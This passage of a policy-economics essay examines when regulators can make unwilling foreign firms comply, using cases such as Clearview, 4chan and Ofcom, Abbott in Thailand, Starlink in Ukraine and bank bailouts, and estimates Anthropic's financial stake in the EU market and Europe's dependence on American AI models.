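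If that is true, the model predicts the result. Clearview earns almost nothing in Europe, so V is close to zero. It has no property there, so A is also close to zero. The cost of complying could equal the value of the whole company. A European regulator cannot change any of these quantities by imposing a fine, however large.

Clearview has behaved differently when a court could enforce orders against it. In 2022 it settled a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling access to its database to most private companies nationwide. It later gave the victims in a class action a claim on 23 per cent of its value because it could not afford to pay them in cash. The conduct at issue was the same as in Europe, although the American demands were less drastic than deleting Europeans' faces from the database.

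### 4chan and the unpaid British fines

4chan is in a similar position to Clearview, except that it has users in Britain. Ofcom opened its case in June 2025, after the site ignored a request for its assessment of the risk from illegal content. That October, Ofcom issued its first fine, £20,000 for failing to supply information. Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025) records that in March 2026 the regulator added fines of £450,000 over age checks, £50,000 over the missing risk assessment and £20,000 over the site's terms of service. It also set penalties totalling £800 a day, but these could run only until 1 June, so further delay after that date added nothing to what 4chan owed.

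4chan and another American forum, Kiwi Farms, lost their suit against Ofcom on 15 September 2026. The judge found that Ofcom was immune from being sued over its regulatory work because it is part of a foreign government. He wrote that the forums were using American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield" (Curcio, 2026, *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act*). He left open whether the fines violated the American constitution's protection of free speech and whether Ofcom could collect them, so the ruling brought Ofcom no closer to collecting.

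4chan was still accessible in Britain on 20 October. It remains in breach of its duties, so Ofcom could still ask a court to block the site or to order payment and advertising companies to stop serving it. Byrne, the site's lawyer, writes that 4chan has already taken a block into account and is willing to accept one. That may be bravado, but it is what one would expect from a firm with a small stake in the market. With a block, Ofcom could protect most British children from the site even if 4chan still refused to comply.

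*Online Safety Act*, a letter to the Lords committee (Griffiths, 2026), reports that by 6 October Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total, and that two providers had paid £135,000 between them. Ofcom had therefore collected less than 2 per cent of the money. (The "eleven fines" in the news report evidently referred to the number of companies fined.) In September the politician Lisa Nandy conceded that there was "really a problem" with Ofcom's ability to enforce the rules (Koopman, 2026, *Lisa Nandy admits 'problem' with Ofcom enforcement of online safety rules*).

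But Ofcom chose to begin with small, risky services, most of them overseas, so this is a sample of the companies least likely to pay. Byrne says Ofcom has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and only four, all his clients, have refused. His count can't include every firm that has ignored a fine, and some of the others may have kept quiet. If it is roughly right, though, most of these platforms responded without Ofcom having to collect anything. Some wanted to keep their British users, and some may have had nothing to gain from a fight with a foreign government.

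### DeepSeek and open weights

An open-weight model can remain available in a country after its developer has left. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 as a free app and as a set of parameters that anyone could download. Italy's data protection authority asked what personal data the app collected and where it stored them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores on 29 January. The next day the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data because it had found the company's answers inadequate. As CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) points out, anyone in Italy could still download the model, including from Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models.

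The order still dealt with most of the authority's worry about Italians' conversations, because the app sends users' messages to DeepSeek's computers in China, while a downloaded copy running on someone's own machine sends DeepSeek nothing. The order did not address any personal data that DeepSeek had used in training, and such an order would not help against a model whose answers were themselves dangerous.

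The developer has little at stake in rules about the model itself, because it earns nothing from free downloads and so loses no revenue when a country forbids them. The EU AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. It exempts some open models, but not the most powerful ones. The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, but cannot recall copies that other people already have.

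CEPS, a Brussels think tank, proposes that the EU put duties on the websites that distribute models, mainly Hugging Face and GitHub. These companies have European users and, in Hugging Face's case, a large office in Paris, so European regulators have leverage over them. This would make a banned model harder to find, and a company that wants to obey the law would probably not look for it elsewhere. Determined users would still get it, because files also spread through mirror sites and direct sharing, as CEPS concedes. Regulators can more easily reach local businesses that build the model into their products.

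DeepSeek did respond to Italy's competition regulator, which had opened a separate case because the chatbot did not warn people clearly enough that it could make things up. The regulator closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. DeepSeek gave up almost nothing by making that promise, which fits the pattern of other firms that gave way to governments with little power over them.

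### What the firm must need

A government forced ZTE to obey even though the firm could have done without that country's customers, and the 4chan case shows that having users in a country does not by itself give the regulator power. The claim holds in a corrected form: to make an unwilling firm obey a costly rule, a regulator must control something the firm needs, such as access to the market.

A regulator controls something a company needs only if it has the legal power to use it for enforcement. The Commerce Department could cut off ZTE's supply of parts because ZTE had broken export rules, but could not have done so to enforce an American law on privacy or advertising. Similarly, Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service over an unpaid fine alone, even though British internet providers would have to obey such an order. A country's ministries and courts may hold much that a company needs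 but have no authority to use it on the regulator's behalf.

The corrected principle could become as empty as the stretched version of the market claim if people applied it only afterwards, calling whatever made a firm comply its "need". People can use it to predict what a firm will do only if they first work out what the firm would lose and how soon it could find a replacement. For a foreign technology company, that includes its local sales, its suppliers, its banks, where its managers live and travel, and what else its owners have in the country.

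## When a government depends on the firm it regulates

A regulator may control something a firm badly needs and still not withhold it. In the worked example above, the country would lose 9 a year by closing the market and gain only 4. This protects the firm from exclusion but does not by itself let it demand anything. If staying in the country is worth 6 a year to the firm, officials will not believe that it would leave over a rule costing it 2. If staying is worth only 1, its threat to leave is believable, and the government loses less by dropping the rule (4) than by losing the product (9). The firm then has leverage over the government and can get concessions from it.

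### Four kinds of dependence

Some products have no substitute. The US Food and Drug Administration blocks imports from foreign factories that break its manufacturing rules, but it often exempts medicines in short supply. In 2023 it exempted cancer drugs from an Indian factory run by Intas, where inspectors had found shredded records. The agency could legally have blocked those drugs, but patients would then have gone without them.

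In other cases substitutes exist, but switching is slow and expensive. The British Post Office kept paying Fujitsu to run Horizon, the accounting software whose faults had led to the wrongful conviction of hundreds of sub-postmasters, because the replacement was years late. Plenty of companies can write accounting software, but it was difficult to move thousands of branches to a new system while they stayed open.

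A government may also depend on a firm whose product it could easily replace. If a large bank fails, its losses can bring down other banks that lent to it. If a carmaker moves its factory abroad, people can still buy its cars, but the region loses jobs and tax revenue.

| What the country depends on | Sanctions that become hard to use |
|---|---|
| A product with no substitute | Anything that interrupts supply |
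| A provider that is costly to replace | Sudden exclusion, though a gradual one may be possible |
| A firm whose failure would spread | Any penalty that endangers the firm, including a very large fine or a criminal conviction |
| A firm whose investment supports jobs and taxes | Any measure that makes another country more attractive to invest in |

A fine therefore works well against a profitable company that sells an irreplaceable drug, as long as the company keeps supplying the drug. But the same fine could be too dangerous to impose on a weak bank.

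### Abbott and the Thai licence

Abbott Laboratories, an American drug company, held the patents on Kaletra, a combination of two HIV medicines for patients whose first treatment has stopped working. In 2006 it offered Kaletra to about forty developing countries for $2,200 per patient per year, according to *A win-win solution?* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011). Thailand had promised HIV treatment to everyone who needed it but could not afford to provide it at such prices.

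In January 2007 the Thai health ministry issued a compulsory licence for Kaletra, which allowed the drug to be made or imported without the consent of Abbott, the patent holder. World trade rules permit such licences, and Thai law lets any ministry use a patent for a public service. Abbott offered to cut the price to $167 a month, but the ministry said this was still too high.

In March Abbott withdrew its applications to sell seven new drugs in Thailand. They included an antibiotic, a painkiller and a new version of Kaletra, later sold as Aluvia, that did not need refrigeration. Abbott's spokeswoman said in KFF Health News' *Abbott To Stop Launching New Drugs in Thailand* that the company would submit no more applications "until the government changes its position". Abbott kept selling the drugs it already had on the Thai market, so it gave up only future sales of new ones. A *Wall Street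 Journal* editorial defended the decision partly because other governments might learn from it that breaking patents has consequences.

Within a month Abbott had cut its price for middle-income countries to $1,000. It then offered to register Aluvia in Thailand at that price if the government gave up the licence (aidsmap, *Abbott offers Aluvia to Thailand in return for compulsory licensing halt*), but the ministry refused. In October Thai regulators approved a generic version from Matrix, an Indian manufacturer, and imports began twelve months after the licence. Yamabhai, Mohara and colleagues (2011) estimated in *Government use licenses in Thailand* that 3,421 more patients would receive the drug over five years.

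Abbott's refusal to supply failed to get the licence withdrawn, mainly because Thailand had the legal right to buy a copy and Indian manufacturers could make one. Without those manufacturers, the licence would have been worth much less. The licence did not replace Abbott's other six drugs, and the estimate of extra patients does not subtract anyone who went without them.

Thai law could not make Abbott sell them either. The competition authority rejected a complaint from HIV campaigners, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that decision. Conventus Law (2018), which does not name the company, explains that its turnover was below a billion baht (about $31 million), too low for it to count as dominant. The low turnover may also help explain why Abbott was willing to risk the dispute, since it had little business in Thailand to lose.

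The United States cited the licences when it put Thailand on a list of countries with weak patent protection, and it removed duty-free treatment from three Thai exports, including gold jewellery. Yamabhai and colleagues found that sales of those products to the United States fell while Thailand's total exports grew. They found no link between the licences and foreign investment. Their assessment is not neutral, because they worked for a research programme in the health ministry that issued the licences.

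Other companies responded to the same kind of pressure by supplying more. Thailand suspended its licence for the leukaemia drug imatinib after Novartis agreed to give it free to patients below an income limit. Brazil had earlier won price cuts from Abbott, Merck and Roche by threatening to issue licences, according to *TRIPS, the Doha declaration and paragraph 6 decision*. A government can thus reduce its dependence on a supplier before anyone makes a substitute, if the supplier believes that someone soon could.

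### Starlink in Ukraine

Ukraine had no comparable remedy for SpaceX's Starlink, because even with permission to copy the network, it would still have had to launch satellites. Ukrainian forces have used Starlink since 2022 to communicate and to fly drones, but Ukraine was often not the customer. SBS's *Ignorance and a big ego* (2023) reported that private donors and an American aid agency paid for some of the service, and that the Pentagon began buying it for Ukraine in 2023.

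In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut Starlink coverage over part of southern Ukraine in September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Surveillance drones lost their connection and artillery units struggled to aim, according to Semafor's summary, *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine's Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025). SpaceX called the report inaccurate, and Musk has denied giving such an order.

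The evidence that someone restricted the service in October 2026 is much stronger. On 14 October, drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. The next day the limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour before rising again (Meduza, *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink*, 2026). The limits hampered the drones that Ukraine uses to intercept Russian attack drones. The defence ministry said the limits were gone by 24 October (Ravid, *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*, 2026).

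Who ordered the limits is still in dispute. Three unnamed American and Western officials told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). The White House described a "technical malfunction", and a senior official denied that President Trump had made any such request (*White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say*, h.ua, 2026). Washington was reportedly pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Musk first said that the US government decided such limits, but after full service had returned he wrote, "We simply enforced our terms" (Zoria, *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning*, 2026).

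Ukraine's case shows how few ways a government has to respond to a firm it depends on. President Zelensky publicly called the slowdown a "big mistake", but he could not ban Starlink without cutting off his own soldiers. He also could not be sure whether to bargain with the company or with Washington. Ukraine was not trying to enforce a rule against SpaceX, however, so the case is not direct evidence of whether a fine or an order would have worked.

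### Banks, investment and structural power

The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained in *Politics and Markets* (1977) why governments depend even on firms that supply nothing unusual. In a market economy, private managers decide how much to produce, how many people to hire and where to build. A government can restrict what they do but cannot easily order them to invest, and voters punish politicians when unemployment rises. Officials therefore try to encourage investment, often before any company asks. Political scientists call this influence structural power, and contrast it with the "instrumental" power that companies get from lobbying and campaign donations.

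Business sometimes loses, although Lindblom's argument, taken alone, seems to imply that it always wins. David Vogel's *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) shows that American companies lost a long series of fights over environmental and consumer law starting in the late 1960s. Vogel thought people worry less about harming business when the economy looks strong. Officials' fear of losing investment, like any estimate of D, can change even if the firm does not.

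When the British and American governments rescued their banks in October 2008, both needed the banks to survive, and both wanted healthy banks to take public money alongside weak ones so that accepting it would not mark a bank as failing. In Britain, HSBC refused, and the government ended up with large stakes in two of the weakest banks, RBS and Lloyds. In the United States, the Treasury summoned the heads of nine large banks and told them to accept a combined $125 billion. The chairman of Wells Fargo objected, but his bank took the money.

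Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke argue in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014) that HSBC could refuse to join the British bailout because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain. The American banks expected to earn most of theirs in the United States, under regulators they could not risk defying. American taxpayers therefore shared in the profits of the healthy banks, while British taxpayers did not. This is good evidence for the weak version of the claim, since both governments would have lost enormously from a banking collapse, and the one whose market the banks needed more got better terms. With only two countries, though, differences in the law or the negotiators' skill could also have mattered.

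In his doctoral thesis, *The politics of bank bailouts*, Reinke (2014) concludes that governments rescue banks because capitalist democracies cannot function without them, and that campaign donations do not buy better terms. He adds that governments can still make banks pay for their protection.

Prosecutors have faced the same problem. In December 2012 HSBC paid $1.9 billion to settle American charges that it had let Mexican drug traffickers launder money and had broken sanctions. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges if the bank kept to the terms of the settlement for five years. A few months later the attorney general, Eric Holder, told a Senate committee that some banks were so large that it became "difficult for us to prosecute them", because of warnings that charges could harm the national or even the world economy. He later insisted that no bank was too big to jail. But in 2016 a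 report by the Republican staff of a House committee found that the Justice Department's leaders had overruled an internal recommendation to prosecute HSBC, after British regulators warned that prosecution could cause a financial disaster.

Prosecutors worried about repeating the case of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. It collapsed in 2002 after they charged it over the Enron scandal, and most of its 28,000 American employees lost their jobs. The danger came from the automatic consequences of a conviction, which officials could change. By 2014 prosecutors were asking banking regulators in advance whether a bank that pleaded guilty would lose its licence. They then obtained guilty pleas from Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas, and both banks stayed open.

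### Power that leaves no trace

A company with structural power may never have to threaten anyone. If ministers expect a rule to make a factory close, they may drop the rule before publishing it. Woll (2016) compared bank rescues and concluded that the financial industry had the most structural power when it took no collective action. Denmark's banks were organised and negotiated as a group, and they had to contribute to the cost of their own rescue. Ireland's banks were not organised, and the public bore most of the cost.

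A firm's silence is ambiguous evidence, however. The firm may also say nothing because a rule burdens it little or because it expects nobody to enforce the rule. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need evidence of what officials would have done if they had depended on the firm less.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similarly dirty air. East Chicago, which had several large employers, passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had founded and still dominated, did not pass one until 1962. U.S. Steel took almost no part in the local debate, and Crenson concluded that its reputation for power was enough to keep the subject off the agenda. The two towns may have differed in other ways, but he also found in a survey of 51 American cities that pollution was less likely to become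 an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

Other researchers ask the officials. Tasha Fairfield interviewed policymakers in Argentina, Bolivia and Chile to learn whether they had expected investors to leave over taxes on business and the wealthy, including taxes they had considered but not proposed. Officials may blame investors for a choice they wanted to make anyway. Internal records are harder to slant afterwards, so the documents behind the House report on HSBC are more persuasive than Holder's public remarks. Timing can also be evidence, because if a regulator starts to enforce an old rule soon after a rival supplier arrives, dependence probably explains the earlier delay.

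### Why dependence may not last

The main objection to the idea of reversed leverage is that the condition is temporary. Thailand imported its substitute within a year. Ukraine will need much longer, as Averre (2026) explains in *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk*. OneWeb, the only large European network, has more than 600 satellites, but its terminals cost as much as $10,000 and are heavy. Even the backpack version weighs about nine kilograms. The EU does not expect to launch its own network's first satellites until 2029. Ukraine has one satellite of a planned network in orbit. SpaceX launched it and will also launch OneWeb's next satellites, so these substitutes still depend on SpaceX. How soon a substitute could be ready matters just as much for Europe's reliance on American AI.

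Threatening to withhold a product makes customers look for alternatives sooner. On 22 October, eight days after the speed limits began, the Finnish companies ICEYE and Nokia agreed with Ukraine's defence ministry to explore a separate satellite network. Musk may have seen this risk earlier. According to dev.ua, Musk hinted after Trump returned to office that he might disable Starlink in Ukraine, but went back to denying that he would once Ukraine and its allies started looking for alternatives. A supplier that hopes to sell to a country for decades has good reason to reassure it. Threats make more sense for a firm like Abbott in Thailand, which had little to lose there and feared that other countries would copy the licence.

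The firm may also need the government as a customer or protector. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, according to Ya Libnan's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine* (2026), so it can put pressure on SpaceX even though it also relies on the company. Ukraine buys too little from SpaceX to have that kind of influence. The Pentagon and Anthropic also depend on each other through the Pentagon's use of Claude. Banks rely on the state for deposit insurance and emergency loans.

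Finally, a country may need what a firm does without needing its current owners. In September 2008 American regulators seized Washington Mutual, a failing bank with more than $300 billion in assets, and sold its business to JPMorgan Chase. Its branches opened as usual the next morning, while its shareholders lost almost everything. Regulators could do this because the branches, staff and accounts were in the United States. Ukraine could not keep Starlink running in the same way by seizing the terminals on its territory, because SpaceX controls the satellites.

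## How much frontier AI developers and foreign markets need each other

Europe is a much bigger customer of American AI developers than Ukraine is of SpaceX, so the developers would lose significant revenue by leaving. Neither their loss nor Europe's is known exactly, but published figures narrow the range and show which unknowns matter most.

### What the developers earn abroad

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news report on its IPO documents, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). The report appeared a month before Anthropic published its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, puts total 2025 revenue at $4.585 billion, so the foreign share was roughly $1.5 billion. That figure combines EU countries such as Germany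 with others such as Japan and Canada, so it is only an upper limit for the EU. It is also out of date. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was almost $17 billion, nearly four times the total for 2025, and the mix of countries may have changed.

Eastmoney also reported that about 47 per cent of 2025 sales came through partners such as Amazon and Google. A European bank that rents computers from Amazon can buy Claude through the same account, so any regional total depends partly on how the companies record such sales. The cloud companies also have data centres and large businesses in Europe, so a regulator could order them to stop offering a model there, whatever the developer decided.

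The figures for the other two leading developers are less useful. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which journalists made public. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports revenue by region, but most of that revenue comes from advertising.

| Company | Closest available figure | Why it does not measure the EU's share of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About a third of 2025 revenue from outside the US | Combines all foreign countries |
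| OpenAI | $13.07 billion of revenue in 2025 | No split by region |
| Google | 29 per cent of Alphabet's 2024 revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Combines three regions, and most of the revenue is from advertising |

Meyers noted in a paper for the Centre for European Reform that most large American technology firms do not report European revenue separately, but their published figures are consistent with Europe being their most important foreign market. Europe is probably the most important foreign market for American AI firms too. Anthropic has opened an office in Milan, its sixth in Europe (two of the others, London and Zurich, are outside the EU), and a company would be unlikely to do that in a market it considered marginal.

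### Why a lost market may not be a pure loss

Meyers's argument that digital companies cannot make up lost European sales holds when an extra user costs almost nothing to serve, so that X, the value of the freed capacity elsewhere, is close to zero. An AI developer can copy its model at no cost, but each answer occupies expensive chips for a time. Sacra reports that Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter, or 58 cents for every dollar of revenue, including computing for research and training. When a developer has more customers than its chips can serve, it can use the chips that served Europe for customers it would otherwise turn away. In *Import Imperatives* (2026), Leicht warns importing countries that computing power is so easy to put to other uses that exporters may sometimes want to supply a foreign market less and give the capacity to domestic customers or large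 training runs.

Chips were scarce in 2026. In March, Anthropic tightened its limits on how much paying customers could use Claude at peak hours, according to *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026). By May it had agreed to rent part of the Colossus data centre from xAI, a competitor, for $1.25 billion a month. A filing by SpaceX, xAI's parent, revealed the contract (Smalera, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*). By November Anthropic had two such agreements with SpaceX, which would cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

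To get capacity at short notice, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* says the alternatives were to limit customers' usage or delay new customers.

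The deal with xAI is an example of diversion. xAI had more computing power than its own chatbot needed, and it immediately found a buyer in a rival developer. While the whole industry is short of chips, a developer that leaves a market can rent out the chips it used there, so it doesn't need to find new customers for its own models. Google already rents out computing power on a large scale, including to its competitor Anthropic, which has committed to pay it at least $121 billion, according to Sacra.

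Diverting capacity to other customers will seldom replace everything the firm has lost. Those customers may pay less than the Europeans did, and finding new business customers takes time. But a developer that rents chips at a high price can also stop renting the most expensive ones if it loses a market. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for the first and March for the second. If Anthropic left Europe, ending them would bring in no new revenue but would cut some of its highest costs.

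### What happens if the shortage ends

Demand already appears to be growing more slowly. Anthropic's revenue rose 144 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026 and 47 per cent between the second and third. Newcomer and Dotan (2026) wrote in June that OpenAI was considering price cuts as customers' enthusiasm for very heavy use faded and competition increased. Anthropic estimates that its own price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

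Anthropic cut prices in the same months that it paid extra for short-term capacity, so competition and more efficient models are more likely reasons for falling prices than idle chips. *Build AI, Don’t Block Access*, a paper from the American think tank ICLE, forecasts that shortages of advanced chips and memory will last through at least 2027 and says large buyers have already reserved much of the existing capacity for years. But demand for AI could slow more suddenly than anyone can build a chip factory, which could ease the shortage sooner.

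If Anthropic had too few customers, its contracts would make losing Europe more costly. The company has committed itself to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, of which $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed obligations with customers who can leave at any time. However, Cape Fear Advisors counts $213.8 billion of commitments that depend on a supplier's financing, facilities or approvals, or that can be terminated. With too few customers, Anthropic would have to pay for European capacity whether or not it sold anything in Europe. Each euro of lost revenue would then leave it almost a euro worse off, as Meyers says is the case for ordinary software. The EU would therefore gain leverage over the company without taking any action.

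### Why developers still want foreign customers

Even while chips are scarce, a developer has reasons beyond that year's profit to stay in Europe. One is its share price. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Sacra, which has since put the valuation at $1.5 trillion. Even the May figure is about fourteen times annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, so investors must expect revenue to grow a great deal. They would be alarmed if the company gave up a large, rich market, even if it sold the same computing capacity elsewhere that year, because it expects to have far more chips by 2030 and would need customers to use them.

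Training costs also make developers need foreign markets. Training a model costs as much for half the world as for all of it, so revenue from each market helps pay for the next model. OpenAI's costs in 2025 were $34 billion, more than two and a half times its revenue, and losing any market would make that gap harder to close.

If a developer left a market, most of its customers there would go to its rivals. Sacra reports that companies often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new models appear. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The developer would also lose any growth in those customers' spending, and Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. A multinational that cannot use Claude in its Frankfurt office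 may well choose another model for New York too, in which case the developer would lose revenue that European figures don't include.

A developer can lose foreign customers just by seeming unreliable. After the American order of June 2026 shut down two of Anthropic's models, David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted in Fortune (2026), thought foreign customers might gradually move to other suppliers. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 47 per cent in the following quarter, so any such loss was small compared with new demand.

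An AI developer can also use its chips for research. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using its models to help build better models, and reports that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. The chips that served Europe could therefore do research even if no other customer wanted them, so X is unlikely to fall to zero, although it does for ordinary software. The value of that research is hard to estimate. But Anthropic's managers rented expensive chips in 2026 when they could have moved more capacity from research to serving customers, or the reverse. This suggests that they valued an extra chip about equally in either use. Anthropic would still need revenue, since customers help to pay for the research.

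### What Europe would lose without American models

The order of June 2026 briefly cut off Europe's access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. The British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost a model they were using (Nolan 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

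Shamir, an analyst at the research institute RAND Europe, argued a week after the order that the harm would probably be modest in the short run. Most work in the European economy did not need Anthropic's strongest models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and remained on sale, and open-weight models were only months behind. Businesses often choose cheaper Chinese models anyway when those can do the job. Shamir expected the losses to compound only if the restriction lasted and the gap between American models and the alternatives grew much wider.

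The argument is persuasive for the loss of one developer's newest models. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only days earlier, so few customers had built anything that depended on it. Losing a model after a year of use would be worse, because customers would have to rewrite and retest their software. Shamir recognised that dependence can grow in this way, and thought Europe was lucky that public administrations and critical infrastructure did not yet rely on American models as heavily as on American cloud services.

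If the EU excluded only Anthropic, the company's European customers could go to OpenAI or Google, so D, the loss that remains after finding the best substitute, would be fairly small. D would be larger if all three left, because European customers would have to use Mistral or open-weight models. The chip shortage can raise D even if only Anthropic leaves, because when OpenAI and Google have no spare capacity, they cannot take on all of its European customers at once without turning away others or raising prices. The shortage also makes it easier for a developer to replace its European customers, which weakens the EU further.

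Leicht and the legal scholar Mikołaj Barczentewicz think that even a small gap in capability could be dangerous. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* (2026), Barczentewicz gives the example of computer security, where a defender has to secure a whole system but an attacker needs to find only one hole. If defenders get a better model several months before attackers do, they can find and repair many of the holes first. They lose that advantage if both get it at the same time, so a few months can decide whether an attack succeeds. He says the same of military and intelligence work and of financial trading.

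*Import Imperatives* extends the argument to the whole economy. Leicht points out that high-frequency traders spend fortunes to gain microseconds, and expects more industries to work this way as AI makes competition faster and more international. He also worries that if companies and citizens use the best models to write legal challenges and regulatory filings, officials with weaker models may be unable to keep up. He admits that this is uncertain and argues only that these outcomes are likely enough for a responsible government to keep its access to the best models.

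Shamir agrees that Europe needs frontier models for cyberdefence and competitiveness in the long run, so the disagreement is mainly about which uses matter and how soon. A translation agency with a six-month-old model can do everything it did six months ago. It suffers only if rivals with the newer model win its customers, which takes time and depends on how much better the newer translations are. A hospital's security team may suffer immediately if criminals have caught up. The case for a large, general loss depends on the assumption that much of the economy will come to resemble computer security or high-frequency trading. That may happen, but the examples come from fields where small advantages mattered before AI.

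Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, doubts that Europe should join the race. In Nolan's article, she asked whether a gap of a few percentage points would justify the cost of closing it, and said that the fear of falling behind helps the companies that sell the technology. She would prefer smaller, more efficient models that need less electricity and smaller data centres. In Emerson's terms, a country reduces a provider's power over it by caring less about having the best model. Her argument works well for routine tasks, but a few points on a general test can hide a larger difference in a specific skill, such as the wide gap between Kimi K3 and the best closed models in the simulated network attack.

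### Open-weight models and the computers to run them

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, is a useful test of what Europe could substitute for American models. Barczentewicz estimated that it was four or five months behind Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and five or six months behind Mythos and Fable. On DeepSWE, a programming test, it scored between two Anthropic models from February and April. After using GLM-5.2, he expected that it could do most of what he used American models for, with more guidance and checking, although many observers had suspected Chinese developers of preparing their models for tests at the expense of real work. This is one experienced user's impression, mostly from programming, and both Chinese and American developers have since released stronger models.

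He himself replaces frontier models only in some of his work. For a legal research system he uses small open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, and he sometimes has a frontier model manage the work of GLM-5.2 and check the results. He still writes his software with frontier models because weaker ones would waste his time on difficult tasks. He also warns that a cheap model can become expensive once a company has paid specialists to adapt it. American firms use open-weight models as substitutes too. Sacra notes that the programming company Cursor built one of its models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so Anthropic has to worry about open-weight competition at home as well as in Europe.

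Leicht doubts that Europe can rely on such models for long. He writes that they are usually a generation behind and that Chinese developers may stop giving away their best models once other countries depend on them. Europeans could keep running the copies they had already downloaded, but these would fall further behind every month. D would then start small and grow for a country that relies on open-weight models.

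Running an AI model also requires computers. The EU relies on non-EU countries for more than 80 per cent of its technology and 70 per cent of its cloud computing, according to figures from EU institutions that Nolan cites. A European company that replaced Anthropic's Claude with a Chinese model would often run it on a cloud owned by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, so it would still depend on an American company that is subject to American law.

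European cloud companies can run smaller models well but have more difficulty with the largest ones. The consultancy SemiAnalysis grades companies that rent out groups of AI chips on reliability, networking and similar qualities, and ICLE found only three with headquarters in the EU in the top three grades: Nebius (which came out of the 2024 break-up of the Russian company Yandex), Scaleway and GCORE. The ranking measures suitability for demanding work, so it is weak evidence of whether Europe could run an ordinary office assistant. Barczentewicz, who wrote the ICLE paper, opposes rules that would push Europeans away from American clouds, and these figures support his case. They also show a dependence that any regulator of American AI companies has to take into account.

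### Putting figures into the model

These figures allow a rough estimate of what Anthropic has at stake in the EU. Four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion a year. The EU's share is unknown, but it must be below a third if the 2025 figure still holds, since Britain, Japan, India, Canada and others account for some of that third. A range of 5 to 25 per cent should therefore include it. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept more than 70 cents of each dollar of revenue in spring 2026 after paying for the computing that served its customers. At 70 cents, V, the yearly profit from the EU, is between $2.4 billion and $11.9 billion.

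The stake also depends on how much of that profit Anthropic could replace by using the freed chips elsewhere. The table leaves out A, which covers any property European governments could take and any supplies they could deny.

| Share of the lost profit that the freed chips replace | Stake if the EU provides 5% of revenue | Stake if the EU provides 25% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 billion | $11.9 billion |
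| Half | $1.2 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Nine-tenths | $0.24 billion | $1.2 billion |

Suppose a rule requires documents, tests and staff that cost $100 million a year. That is less than the stake in every cell, so Anthropic would do better to comply than to leave if it believed the EU would otherwise exclude it. In the bottom left cell, it would comply only if it thought the chance of exclusion was above about 42 per cent, while in the top right cell a 1 per cent chance would be enough.

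A rule that delayed or weakened models for customers everywhere would cost much more. If it reduced worldwide revenue by 2 per cent, it would cost Anthropic about $1.4 billion a year. The company would then comply in both cells of the top row and leave in both cells of the bottom row. In the middle row, its choice would depend on the EU's share. If the rule reduced worldwide revenue by 10 per cent, or $6.8 billion, the company would leave in every cell except the top right.

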